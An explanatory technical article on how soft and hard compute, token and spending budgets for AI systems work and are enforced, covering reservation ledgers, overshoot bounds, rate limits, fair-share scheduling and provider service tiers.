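# Soft and hard compute and usage budgets for AI systems, and how they are enforced

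## What a budget consists of, and what makes it soft or hard

A budget for an AI system limits how much computing power, text or money the system may use. For example, a programmer may limit how much text a coding agent produces in one run, a company may give its staff a monthly sum to spend on a chatbot, and a legislature may attach duties to any AI model trained with more than a stated amount of computation. A hard budget blocks or stops any further use once use reaches the limit. A soft budget lets the work continue, but the excess leads to a warning, a slowdown, lower priority or a charge.

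People set these limits for several reasons. Companies that buy AI services want predictable bills. Operators of shared machines want to divide them fairly. For example, the DOE Office of Science's *ALCC Allocation Request Cap* bars any research project from requesting more than 2 million of the 20 million node-hours available on Frontier, an American national supercomputer (a node is one of the many computers that make up the machine). Policymakers may want to prevent dangerous systems. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that hardware suits this purpose because chips are physical objects that officials can detect, count and withhold, whereas data and algorithms are easy to share. It also discusses changing the overall speed of AI progress. Deliberately delaying the arrival of AI of a given capability is now called pacing,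 and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats it as a question of how a leading developer divides its computing power among serving customers, advancing its models and researching safety.

### The units

Compute is the computing work used to train or run AI. In training, a developer passes very large amounts of data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Inference is running the trained model to answer a question or do a task. Training is the most compute-intensive part of development, as Sastry and colleagues explain, but inference can also use a lot of compute in total because a developer can run many copies of a trained model at once.

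The smallest unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), one arithmetic operation on a chip. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. FLOP/s means operations per second and measures the speed of a chip or data centre.

A GPU-hour is one AI chip (a graphics processing unit, or GPU) running for one hour. Chips differ in speed, so anyone adding up GPU-hours from different chips has to convert them to a common type first. If a chip sustains 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 2.8 million GPU-hours. Ten thousand such chips would finish it in twelve days. A thousand would use the same total at a tenth of the rate and take just under four months.

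Customers who use someone else's model rarely see either unit. Providers bill them by the token, which is roughly a short word or part of one. A request uses input tokens (the question and any attached material) and output tokens (the answer). With many current models, it also uses reasoning tokens, which the model generates while working out the answer. Providers multiply these counts by a price, so a budget can also be set in dollars or in credits, a provider's own accounting currency.

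The choice of unit matters because a budget limits only the resource it measures. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the main legal compute thresholds and finds that all of them apply to training and none to inference. According to Ansari, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass may take only 10^24 FLOP of training in a model that makes many attempts at inference. A limit on training compute would miss this substitution of inference for training.

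### Scope, period, meter and limit

Every budget has six parts: a unit, a scope, a period, a meter, a limit and a response when use reaches the limit. Most of them appear in the settings file for Hadrian, software through which an organisation's programs send requests to AI models. The file gives an amount in dollars, a daily or monthly period, a warning level that defaults to 80% of the amount, and the action to take when spending exceeds the budget. The scope depends on who owns the access key, which can be a user, a project, a team or the whole organisation.

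A budget's scope is whose use counts toward it, which can range from one request or one run of an agent to a whole company or country. Scopes can overlap. OpenAI's *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* describes monthly limits for individual users and a spending cap for the whole workspace, which apply independently. A user who reaches a limit of 6,000 credits loses access even if plenty of credits remain in the shared pool. Where several user limits could apply, an individual override takes precedence, then the highest limit among the user's groups, then the workspace default. Someone in two groups with limits of 7,000 and 8,000 credits therefore gets 8,000, so joining a second group can raise a person's budget without anyone deciding to raise it.

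The period is the time after which the count returns to zero. Most of Anthropic's paid Claude plans combine a five-hour limit with a weekly one, while a research laboratory may count usage over a whole year. A longer period lets usage vary more from day to day. A team with 30,000 units a month can use 1,400 on a busy Tuesday and use less later, but a team with 1,000 units a day would exceed its budget by doing the same. A threshold on training a single model has no period, since the FLOP accumulate until training ends.

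The meter is whatever counts the use. Counting tokens is largely a solved problem. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all do it for each request in their commercial services. Knowing the total before a task finishes is harder. The exact number of credits that some ChatGPT tasks use is known only when they finish, so a task that starts under the limit can end slightly above it. This excess is called the overshoot. An operator can reduce it by reservation, which means setting aside the most a request could use before the request runs.

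The last component is the limit itself, a number, and the same label can mean different things in different settings. In OpenAI's workspace controls, a group set to "No limit" inherits the workspace default, while "No limit" on the overage setting allows unlimited paid use beyond the shared pool.

### The response

A budget is soft or hard because of what happens when spending reaches the limit, not because of any of these five parts. GitHub's *Start monitoring costs with soft budgets* shows this. GitHub, which hosts software projects, lets a customer set a budget and tick a box labelled "Stop usage when budget limit is reached". If the customer leaves the box blank, managers receive an email when spending passes the budget, but usage continues instead of stopping. The customer can change this setting later without changing the amount, the scope or the month.

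OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes the same choice for developers whose software calls OpenAI's models. A spend alert sends a notification when spending reaches a given sum, while a hard spend limit at that sum makes further requests fail with error code 429. OpenAI warns that enforcement is not instantaneous and that recorded spending can slightly exceed the limit. Such a cap still counts as hard because it blocks further use, even if it does so slightly late.

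There are several other responses between the email and the refusal. Stripe's *Usage caps*, a guide for businesses that charge by use, counts slowing the service as a soft response, such as making an interface take longer to respond after a million calls in a month. Engineers call this throttling, and the customer still gets everything but waits longer for it.

Demotion gives work a lower priority or moves it to a lesser service. At Jefferson Lab, an American physics laboratory, a project that has used up its GPU-hours for the year drops so far in priority that it can almost never run while a project with hours left has jobs waiting, according to the lab's *Allocations & fair share*. Chatbot providers instead change the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, when a subscriber on the $200 Pro plan reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro, the conversation continues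 but switches automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking at its medium setting.

A surcharge lets the customer keep both speed and quality by paying extra. Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* describes an arrangement in which subscribers who have turned on usage credits can keep working past their plan's limit at the standard per-token price. They can continue until they reach a monthly spending limit they set or their balance runs out.

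Refusal turns away new work, while shutdown also ends work in progress. The cloud-hosting company Railway shuts down a customer's running programs once their use exceeds the hard limit, according to its *Usage limits*. Agents are often shut down in the same way. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) reports that in earlier research on coding agents, the budget appears only as a cap that ends the run. Shutdown can waste more than refusal because a half-finished task may be worth nothing, yet its tokens are still billed.

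Many budgets combine these responses. Anthropic applies a surcharge up to the customer's own spending limit and stops usage beyond it. The National Supercomputer Centre's *The hard limit for how much computing time a project may use* explains a similar two-stage rule at the Swedish centre. Most of the cost of its Tetralith machine is fixed, so the centre lets projects run past their allocation rather than waste idle time. It stops them at 1.5 times the allocation, mainly because long jobs started on a quiet Sunday evening would otherwise block more urgent work on Monday. Such a budget is soft at 1.2 times the allocation and hard at 1.5 times, so calling it "soft" or "hard" is ambiguous unless the amount is given.

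The reason for a budget partly explains what happens when a user exceeds it. If the budget is meant to keep machines from sitting idle, it makes sense to demote the excess work to low priority, where it uses capacity nobody else wanted. A seller worried about its costs can accept a surcharge that covers them. A surcharge is much less useful when the budget is meant to prevent a dangerous system, because the danger remains after the developer has paid.

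### A team that wants 1,400 units from a budget of 1,000

Suppose a team has a budget of 1,000 units a day, where a unit could be a thousand tokens or one GPU-hour. The team starts work at midnight, uses 100 units an hour and needs 1,400 units to finish. It reaches its limit at 10 a.m., but without a limit it would finish at 2 p.m. In this example, the first 1,000 units are already paid for, the throttle cuts the pace to 20 units an hour, the surcharge is 10 cents a unit, and the alert carries no extra charge.

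| Response at 1,000 units | Used today | Delayed until tomorrow | Charged extra | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 1,400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Throttle | 1,280 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Surcharge | 1,400 | 0 | 400 units ($40) | 0 |
| Hard cap | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 400 |

With the alert, somebody gets an email at 10 a.m. and the team finishes at 2 p.m. as planned, overshooting by 400 units. With the surcharge, the team also finishes at 2 p.m., and whether $40 changes anyone's behaviour depends on who pays it and what the work is worth.

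A throttle is a soft budget with an implicit ceiling. Under the throttle, the team has used only 1,080 units by 2 p.m. It uses another 200 by midnight and carries 120 into the next day, where they count against the new 1,000. No request ever fails, but the team can't use more than 1,280 units in a day, because ten hours at full speed and fourteen at the reduced pace allow no more. If the team wants 1,400 units every day, its backlog grows by 120 a day and reaches 1,200 after ten days.

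Under the hard cap, the last 400 units fail. The team can resubmit them tomorrow, but then the refusal becomes a delay that the team has to manage. After ten such days, the backlog is 4,000 units. The table also assumes that work arrives in small pieces. Suppose the team has used 900 units and submits a single job that needs 500 more. If the system checks only whether the limit has been reached, it will admit the job, and the day's usage will end at 1,400 units, the same total as under the alert. If the system reserves the full 500 units in advance, it will refuse the job, and usage will end at 900.

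### Strict rules and applied rules

So far the example has assumed that the response follows. But a rule can be strict on paper without anyone applying it, and people easily confuse strictness with enforcement because the word "hard" seems to cover both.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposals for international agreements. It calls a compute threshold strict if the agreement prohibits activity above it, and regulated if activity above it requires a licence or monitoring. One proposal has a strict threshold at 10^27 FLOP of training and a regulated one at 10^25. These terms describe only an agreement's written rules. The paper separately examines whether inspectors could find the chips. If hidden facilities go undetected, the agreement restrains only the compute that its parties choose to disclose, however strict its wording.

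The same gap exists on a small scale. *GPU and CPU Usage Limitation Imposed on General Accounts*, a notice from ICER, Michigan State University's computing centre, limits ordinary accounts to 10,000 GPU-hours and announces that Slurm, the program that decides which jobs run, now enforces the limit. Jefferson Lab also runs Slurm and gives each project an allocation in GPU-hours, but has chosen not to have Slurm enforce it as a limit. A researcher could not tell from the numbers alone which of the two would stop a job.

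Even a working hard cap can let usage exceed the limit. Edgee, whose software routes requests between AI models, rejects requests above a usage limit but notes that its "Limits fail open", meaning that requests go through when the check itself breaks down. Administrators can also allow more usage. In OpenAI's workspaces, users can by default ask for a higher limit, and an administrator approves or denies each request. If the administrator approves every request, users only have to ask in order to exceed the original cap.

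In the example, if the team's contract limits it to 1,000 units a day but no one blocks the excess, the team still uses 1,400 units and nothing is refused. This is the same result as in the alert row of the table, though possibly without the email. A strict cap that nobody enforces therefore works as a rather weak soft budget. The $40 surcharge, if the billing system always collects it, gives the team more reason to stop at 1,000 than the unenforced cap does.

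## How a hard cap stops use before the limit is passed

A hard cap has to refuse a request before anyone knows how much of the budget it will use. Software can count the input in advance, but it can't count the output until the model has generated it.

### Why checking after each request overshoots

The simplest cap adds up the cost of finished requests and stops sending new ones once the total reaches the limit, so even a single agent can overshoot with its last request. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested this on an agent stuck in a retry loop with a two-cent cap. Five common set-ups overshot in all 30 of their runs. Two of them tracked dollars but checked the total only after each call returned. The other three were agent frameworks that limit steps or turns rather than dollars, though Khan's catalogue of overspending incidents shows people relying on those limits to cap spending.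 Khan's own library, which can refuse a call before sending it, overshot in none of its 30 runs.

Those 30 runs are weaker evidence than they look, because the test ran the model with its randomness set to zero and each run nearly repeated the last. Khan puts more weight on 160 runs of the library at several levels of randomness, none of which went over the limit either.

Simultaneous requests make the problem worse. If ten requests check the total at the same moment, they all get the same figure, because a request adds nothing to the total until it finishes.

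It is possible to put a bound on the overshoot. Let r be the highest rate at which finished requests add cost, and d the metering delay, meaning the longest time before a finished request shows up in the total. Let n be the number of requests in progress just before the total reaches the cap, and c the most that any one of them can cost. When the meter reaches the cap, real spending may already be ahead of it by r × d, and the requests in progress can add another n × c. So:

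overshoot ≤ r × d + n × c

If a company's agents spend $2 a minute and its meter runs five minutes behind, the company can go $10 over its cap before the meter shows that the cap has been reached. Ten requests still in progress, at up to $2 each, can add another $20, for a total of $30 over. With one agent and an instant meter, the most the company can go over is the cost of a single request.

A faster meter reduces only the r × d part. An operator who can't change the software could set the cap $30 below the real limit, but that margin may be too small when something goes wrong, such as an agent that keeps starting new agents, because r and n tend to rise then. The bound also requires a finite c. A request with no output limit has no maximum cost, so there is no way to say how far over the cap it might go.

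### The reservation algorithm

Reservation removes this overshoot. It works as follows:

1. **Estimate.** Count the input tokens, take the output limit that will go with the request, and multiply each by its price. The sum is the worst case.
2. **Reserve.** Check that money spent, money already reserved and the new estimate together fit under the cap. If they do, add the estimate to the reserved total. The check and the addition have to be one indivisible ("atomic") step, so that no other request can read the total in between.
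3. **Refuse.** If the estimate doesn't fit, turn the request away. It never reaches the provider and costs nothing.
4. **Run.** Send the request with its output limit attached.
5. **Settle.** Replace the reservation with the actual charge.
6. **Refund.** Return the difference to the free budget.

Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Costs Tokens*, ran 28,000 trials of financial question-answering under a ledger that works this way. They used GPT-5.4 mini, which cost $0.75 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. At those prices, for a request with 10,000 input tokens and an output limit of 4,000, the ledger would reserve the maximum possible cost of 2.55 cents. If the answer takes only 500 tokens, the actual cost is just under one cent and the ledger releases the rest.

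The algorithm works because spent and reserved money together never exceed the cap, and no request costs more than its reservation. *BOSS* (2026) applies the same rule to a token budget for a single question. Its method makes several attempts at an answer and then has a model judge them. It starts each call only if the most tokens that call could use still fit in the remaining budget.

Khan lists the main assumptions behind this guarantee: the estimate is never lower than the number of input tokens the provider bills, the provider respects the output limit and reports use honestly, and prices do not change during the session.

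### Ten requests and five dollars

Suppose the cap is $100, the account has spent $95, and ten requests arrive at once, each of which may cost $2. If the system doesn't reserve the possible cost of each request before running it, it checks all ten against the same $95 total and runs them all, so spending can reach $115. The overshoot is at most $15, rather than the $20 allowed by the bound above, because the account still had $5 left when the requests started.

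Checking whether $95 plus $2 fits under $100 doesn't help, because all ten requests pass. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes software for running agents, distinguishes this preliminary check from a true reservation. The check rejects a request that could never fit, but it sets aside no budget for the requests it lets through.

With reservation, the first request brings the committed total to $97 and the second brings it to $99. A third would bring it to $101, so the system refuses that request and the seven after it, which keeps spending at or below $99.

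Suppose each request actually costs only 50 cents. All ten would have cost $5 and brought the account to exactly $100, so in hindsight the system didn't need to refuse any of them. It would do better to hold the eight in a queue. Each request that settles at 50 cents frees $1.50 of its reservation for others, and seven of the ten eventually run. The account then stands at $98.50. The remaining $1.50 would pay for the last three requests, but it is too little for a $2 reservation, so they never run.

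### Khan's delegation experiment

Khan tested a similar race with real calls. A parent agent had a budget of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent, and three child agents called Claude Haiku 4.5 at the same time. Each call cost 23 units, and the software's worst-case estimate was 31. Khan ran five versions of the program 30 times each. Some versions used a lock, which lets only one agent at a time read and change the total.

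| Version | Budget | Calls that ran | Units spent | Overshoots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, shared budget, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, shared budget, lock and reservation | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, shared budget, lock and reservation | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split between the children | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split between the children | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

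(The locked Rust version spent so little because it used a much shorter prompt.)

In the version without a lock, all three children checked the budget before any of them had recorded a cost, and together they spent 3 × 23 = 69 units. When Khan varied the budget, this version overshot exactly when the three calls together cost more than the budget. It would have stayed within a budget of 100 units, so a programmer who tested it only with a budget that large would have missed the bug.

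The child agents never exceeded the split budget of 60 units, but they also got no work done. Each received 20 units, less than the estimated 31 per call, so the software refused all three calls, even though 60 units would have been enough for two. Splitting a budget in advance prevents overshoot, but one agent can't use units assigned to another.

Khan's library uses Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects some kinds of mistake before a program can run. The compiler rejects code that copies a budget or keeps using one after handing it to another agent, and all three Rust translations of the faulty program failed to compile. This protects against programmers forgetting the lock. It doesn't enforce the cap any more strictly, since the locked Python version did just as well, and with a single agent a four-line Python counter matched the library.

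The size of the reservation matters much more. The library's default estimator works from the length of the text and doubles its estimate for safety. Over 5,190 calls, it reserved an average of 6.2 times the actual cost. The median was 2.51 times, so a minority of calls with very large reservations raised the average. An adaptive version lowered the median to 2.11. Counting the input with the provider's own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, lowered the ratio to between 1.0 and 1.1 but added roughly one to two seconds to every call.

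### Lost replies and wrong reports

A lock works inside one program. When agents run on several machines, a reservation can also fail because a message goes missing. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example. A coordinator has permission for two payments and assigns one each to workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends its payment, but the reply gets lost, so the controlling software assumes A has crashed and refunds its share. B uses the refunded permission to make a second payment, and then A's original payment goes through. The workers have made three payments with permission for two, although each step looked reasonable when it happened.

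Zhu and Wang's remedy is never to refund a reservation just because time has passed. The reservation stays charged until the receiving system proves that the payment did or didn't happen, or until the operator writes it off for good. *Agent libOS* follows a similar rule and charges the maximum when the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists. Zhu and Wang tested their method with model-checking software and a small two-process experiment, so it is not yet known how well it works in a large commercial system.

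Wrong usage reports are harder to guard against, because the library relies on them for settlement and has no other information with which to detect errors. Khan simulated a provider that reported only half of the real use. Spending went over the cap in 666 of 1,000 sessions, and the average overshoot across all sessions was 13.9%. When the provider reported only a fifth of it, every session went over, by an average of 138%. Comparing the ledger with true billing after every three calls cut that average to 23%, though 593 of the 1,000 sessions still went over.

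The customer's own records can also be incomplete. In an unconfirmed forum post, *128k output tokens spike on narrative generation calls on gpt-5.2*, a developer describes about 256,000 billed tokens missing from a private database. The developer's code didn't record failed attempts, but the provider still charged for them. A ledger can avoid this by counting the full reservation of a failed call as spent, as Khan's library does.

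### Hidden reasoning tokens

Reservation needs a firm limit on output, and reasoning models complicate this because they generate tokens that customers pay for but can't see. Most major providers bill for all of the reasoning but return at most a summary of it with the answer, according to *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025). In a sample response in Anthropic's *adaptive thinking*, reasoning makes up 312 of the 348 billed output tokens, so a client that counted only the answer would record about a tenth of the output.

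OpenAI changed the name of its output limit from `max_tokens` to `max_completion_tokens` because the old setting had described both the number of tokens OpenAI generated and the number the customer received. These numbers were no longer the same with its o1 reasoning models, as Atty explained on the company's behalf in *Why was max_tokens changed to max_completion_tokens?*

Whether an output limit covers hidden reasoning depends on the model. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, max_output_tokens limits reasoning and answer together, and Anthropic describes max_tokens as a hard cap on both. But in an experiment with a graduate economics exam, reported in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent returned more than 20,000 tokens on some calls despite a limit of 8,000, because its reasoning didn't count toward the limit. Khan argues that a client-side cap can't be the main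 protection for reasoning models because the output limit doesn't cover hidden reasoning, which is true of some models but too broad as a general claim. Anyone who reserves budget for several models therefore has to check what the limit covers for each one.

Even a limit that covers everything has to be high. Khan puts hidden reasoning at 5 to 50 times the visible output and found that reservations for Claude's extended thinking were 12 to 40 times the actual cost. A separate cap on reasoning would help, and Khan recommends Anthropic's budget_tokens setting. However, Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes the setting as a target, not a strict cap, and says that Claude 4.7 and later models reject requests that use it. Those models instead have an effort setting, which Anthropic calls soft guidance, so their only hard limit within a request is on total output.

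### Which caps faulty code can bypass

Anthropic notes that when an agent calls tools in a loop, each request has its own output cap, so these caps don't limit the loop's total usage. Operators therefore also need caps with a wider scope, which differ in who enforces them.

| Scope of the cap | Who usually enforces it | Can faulty customer code bypass it? |
|---|---|---|
| One request | The provider | Not while the request runs, but the code can set a higher limit or send more requests |
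| One session or agent | The customer's own software | Yes, by skipping the check or forgetting a lock |
| One account | The provider | No, for calls charged to that account |
| Several providers | The customer's software or a shared gateway | Yes, if the code can call a provider directly |

*Agent Contracts*, a framework for limiting what agents use, shows why session caps depend on careful programming. Zhu and Wang point out that its monitor checks between actions, so a single call can exceed the budget before anyone knows how much it will use. Khan found no overshoot with the same framework when a check ran before each call, but the programmer has to add that check before every call, and a single call without it can exceed the cap.

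Provider-side caps are stronger than caps in the customer's own software because they run on the provider's servers, where the customer's code can't switch them off. They are also coarser, since an account cap can't stop one agent from using up the money meant for the others, and no provider can see what a customer spends with its competitors. Khan recommends using both, with the provider's cap as the outer limit and the customer's software dividing the budget inside it. For a budget that covers several providers, the safest arrangement is a gateway that alone holds the access keys, so that faulty agent code has no other way to reach a model.

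### Idle money, refusals and unfinished work

Most requests use far less than their worst case, so most of the money reserved for them goes unused while they run. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) collected 45,000 responses from three models with an output cap of 65,536 tokens, and only 31 reached the cap. Even for the wordiest model, 99% of responses ended below 22,804 tokens, so reserving tokens up to the cap would have left at least 65% of them unused in nearly every case.

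The burden of reserving too much depends on how the customer pays. Khan calculates that a service running 1,000 sessions a day, at 50 cents each, would tie up $3,000 a day under the default estimator, against $500 of real spending. That is a real burden on a prepaid account. If the provider bills afterwards, the reservation is only a ledger entry, and the harm is that it blocks other work.

A lower output limit shrinks the reservation. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, halving the cap would have cut off only seven correct answers. But a limit can easily be too low. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) raised a limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens and improved 197 of 512 answers. In another of its tests, raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 changed almost nothing. The sensible limit is a little above the normal length of a model's answers, which an operator has to measure for each kind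 of work.

Over-reservation also causes false refusals. Khan connected the library to Rig, a framework for building agents in Rust, and gave it 40 tasks with a cap of five cents. The system ran 22 tasks, refused 18 and spent 4.04 cents. At the average cost of those 22, five cents would have paid for about 27 tasks. So cautious estimates caused roughly five of the refusals, and the rest were needed to keep spending within the cap. With a very small budget, reservation can block every task. At the two lowest caps that Nolasque and colleagues tried, a complete prompt didn't fit, and both of their systems scored zero.

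A hard cap can also waste money that the customer has already spent. OpenAI warns that if a reasoning model reaches its output limit before it starts the answer, the customer may pay for the input and the reasoning but receive nothing visible. The company suggests leaving at least 25,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer when first using these models. Stopping a call that is already running isn't a reliable way to save money. According to *Agent Contracts* (2026), this would need support from the provider's interface, and Khan notes that if a client cancels an answer while it is arriving, the final usage report may never arrive.

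A task that takes many requests can fail between them. For example, an agent may have spent money on thirty steps when the thirty-first is refused because it exceeds the remaining budget. An operator can prevent this by reserving enough for the whole task before it starts, but the reservation must cover the total of every step's worst case. This leaves more money reserved but unspent, and the system rejects more tasks that the budget could have covered.

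## How soft limits slow, demote or charge for extra use

Soft limits avoid the refusals and half-finished tasks that hard caps cause, but how much they reduce total use depends on factors such as how busy the machines are and how much the user minds waiting.

### Token buckets

A token bucket limits the rate of work. Its "tokens" are permits, not the tokens of text that a model processes. The bucket holds at most b permits and refills at a steady rate r. Each unit of work uses one permit. If a request needs more permits than the bucket currently holds, the operator either refuses it or makes it wait.

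At the start of any period the bucket holds at most b permits, and over a time t at most rt more arrive. So:

work admitted in time t ≤ b + rt

The team that uses 100 units an hour and has a budget of 1,000 a day could have a bucket with b = 280 and r = 30 an hour, which admits at most 280 + 30 × 24 = 1,000 units in a day. If the bucket is full at midnight, it loses a net 70 permits an hour and runs out at 4 a.m., when the team has used 400 units. The team then gets 30 units an hour and reaches 1,000 at the following midnight. An ordinary daily budget would have let it run at full speed until 10 a.m. The next day starts with an empty bucket, so the team can use at most 720 units.

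A bucket can therefore enforce a low total only by making work very slow, and commercial providers don't use buckets this way. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes token buckets for customers whose programs call Claude. On the Start tier, a customer can send Claude Opus 5.5 up to 2 million input tokens a minute, or 86.4 billion in 30 days. At an invented price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost $86,400. The tier also caps spending at $500 a month, which a customer running at the full rate would reach in a little over four hours at that price.

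Providers also differ in what they count toward a rate limit. Anthropic leaves out most input stored from earlier requests, so a customer whose input is 80% stored can process 10 million tokens a minute under a limit of 2 million. It counts output as the model produces it, so setting a high maximum output for a request doesn't slow the customer down. According to OpenAI's *Rate limits*, OpenAI instead counts the request's maximum output or its estimated length, whichever is larger. Under a limit of 150,000 tokens a minute, a customer who sets the maximum at the 25,000 tokens that OpenAI suggests reserving for reasoning models could send only six requests a minute, even if each answer took 500 tokens.

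A small bucket can block short bursts of requests. Anthropic warns that it may enforce 60 requests a minute as one a second, so a program that sends ten at once can get errors while staying far below 60. A request larger than b can never run. Other refused requests are only delayed, provided the customer's program waits and tries again. At OpenAI, failed requests also count toward the limit, so retrying constantly prolongs the delay.

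OpenAI also limits how fast traffic grows. Once a customer reaches 1 million input tokens a minute, it should increase its traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes, or it may get errors even while it is within its other limits. A company with a sudden rush of customers would have to spend six steps, or about an hour and a half, growing from 1 million to 10 million tokens a minute.

### Fair-share scheduling

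Operators of shared clusters often control the order in which jobs run instead of their speed. Fair-share scheduling compares a team's recent use of the machine with the share the operator assigned to it. A team that exceeds its share does not lose access. According to SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin*, part of the Slurm documentation, teams below their share go first, and teams above it run when the machine would otherwise be idle.

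SchedMD's *Classic Fairshare Algorithm* gives the formula:

F = 2^(−U/S)

S is the team's assigned share of the machine and U is its share of recent use, both between 0 and 1. A team that has used exactly its share gets F = 0.5. For groups within a team, U also includes some of their neighbours' use. Slurm uses a newer algorithm, Fair Tree, unless the operator chooses the classic one.

If teams A and B are each allotted half the machine but A accounts for 75% of recent use, Slurm gives A a lower fair-share factor than B. To set a job's priority, Slurm multiplies this factor by a weight and adds points for other factors, such as how long the job has waited. One of SchedMD's sample configurations gives fair-share a weight of 10,000 and waiting time a weight of 1,000.

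| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned share, S | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Share of recent use, U | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| F | 2^(−1.5) = 0.354 | 2^(−0.5) = 0.707 |
| Fair-share points | 3,536 | 7,071 |

If everything else is equal, B's jobs go first. Waiting earns a job at most 1,000 points, a limit it reaches after two weeks, so waiting alone would never close the 3,535-point gap.

The gap closes because Slurm gradually discounts old use, which in this configuration counts half as much after two weeks. If B keeps the machine full with new jobs and A runs nothing, A's share of recent use falls from 75% to 37.5% over those two weeks. F is then 0.595 for A and 0.420 for B. With the points for waiting included, a job that A submits today would overtake B's newest jobs in just under a week. Fair-share therefore divides the machine sensibly over a month, but a team that has overused its share may wait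 days for an urgent result.

It can also penalise people for their colleagues' use. In SchedMD's worked example, two users share an account entitled to a tenth of the machine, and one of them has used a quarter of the machine's computing time. The other has never run a job but gets an F of 0.125, while someone in a different account who has used a fifth of the machine's time gets 0.408. SchedMD intends this, because the aim is to keep each account's combined use in line with its share.

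Mesiti explains in *SA2C Tech Chats* that Slurm may still start a low-scoring job early if this delays no job with a higher score. Team A could therefore run small jobs in the gaps that B's larger jobs leave.

### Why demotion does nothing on an idle machine

Low priority slows a team only when others want the same machines. Suppose a cluster can do 200 units of work an hour and other users want D units an hour. The example team wants 100 an hour and drops to the lowest priority at 10 a.m., after its first 1,000 units. It then gets whatever the others leave, up to 100 units an hour, so demotion slows it only if D is more than 100.

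| Others' demand after 10 a.m. | The demoted team's speed | When it reaches 1,400 units |
|---|---|---|
| 50 an hour | 100 an hour | 2 p.m. |
| 150 an hour | 50 an hour | 6 p.m. |
| 200 an hour or more | 0 | Not until others' demand falls |

In the first row, the team finishes as soon as it would with no limit, and it could use 2,400 units that day if it had enough work. In the last row, it stays at 1,000 units, the same as under a hard cap. The operator applies the same rule in every row, so predicting the team's total requires predicting everyone else's demand.

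The Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2* describes soft and hard controls for programs that share a computer's processors. An administrator can give groups of programs weights, such as 100 and 300. When both groups are busy, they get 25% and 75% of the processor time, but either can use all of it when the other is inactive. The administrator can instead set `cpu.max`, which caps the processor time a group may use in each short period, even when the processors would otherwise be idle.

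Weights are better for dividing a machine fairly because they waste no capacity. An operator who wants to hold down total use, for example to save electricity or slow a research programme, needs a limit like `cpu.max` and must accept some idle capacity.

### Grace periods and paired limits

Operating systems have long paired soft limits with hard ones, as in disk quotas. An administrator might give a user a soft limit of 80 gigabytes, a hard limit of 100 and a grace period of seven days. The user can never go above 100. If they go above 80, they have a week to delete enough files to get back under it, after which the system refuses to store anything more until they do. Getting below 80 resets the clock, so someone who briefly clears space every sixth day can stay above the soft limit most of the time.

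A grace period works differently for compute, because nobody can give back GPU-hours they have already used. A team that has used 1,200 units on a budget of 1,000 can only wait for the next budget period or ask for more. The grace period gives the team time to finish its work, but the excess can keep growing. At 100 units an hour, each day of grace allows another 2,400 units, so a grace period also needs a hard limit.

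Linux has a similar pair of limits for memory. When a group of programs exceeds `memory.high`, Linux slows them and tries hard to free memory, but doesn't kill them for exceeding it. If the group reaches `memory.max` and Linux can't free enough memory, it starts killing programs in the group. Memory use can exceed either limit in some circumstances.

The Linux kernel documentation recommends `memory.high` as the main control, because slowing a job gives a supervising program time to grant more memory or end the job. Without a supervisor, the job may stay slow. Administrators can also have the system kill all of a group's programs together, which avoids leaving a half-working job.

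The same reasoning applies to a compute budget. The time available to react is the gap between the soft and hard limits divided by the rate of use. If the team uses 100 units an hour and has a soft limit of 1,000 units and a hard limit of 1,200, an alert at 1,000 leaves two hours before the work stops. Throttling the team to 20 units an hour at that point leaves ten hours, which could be enough for a manager to find the problem in the morning.

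### Batch, flexible and priority service

AI providers sell different priorities as service tiers. Google's *Priority inference* compares the four that it offers for its Gemini models.

| Tier | Price | Time to answer | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 75–100% above standard | Seconds | High |
| Standard | Full price | Seconds to minutes | High to medium-high |
| Flex | Half price | Target of 1–15 minutes | Best effort |
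| Batch | Half price | Up to 24 hours | High for total throughput |

Google's default limit for Priority traffic is 0.3 times the customer's standard rate limit. When traffic exceeds the Priority limit because of congestion, Google handles the excess as Standard and charges the standard price. The customer pays less for the extra requests but may wait longer.

OpenAI's *Fast mode* describes a similar service, called Priority processing until July 2026. It is up to 2.5 times faster than standard and costs twice as much for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI may move some requests to standard speed and price when a customer's traffic grows too quickly, but according to its *Fast mode FAQ*, only if Fast mode is also performing poorly at the time. The idle-machine problem therefore applies here too, because a customer can exceed the growth limit on a quiet day and keep the faster service.

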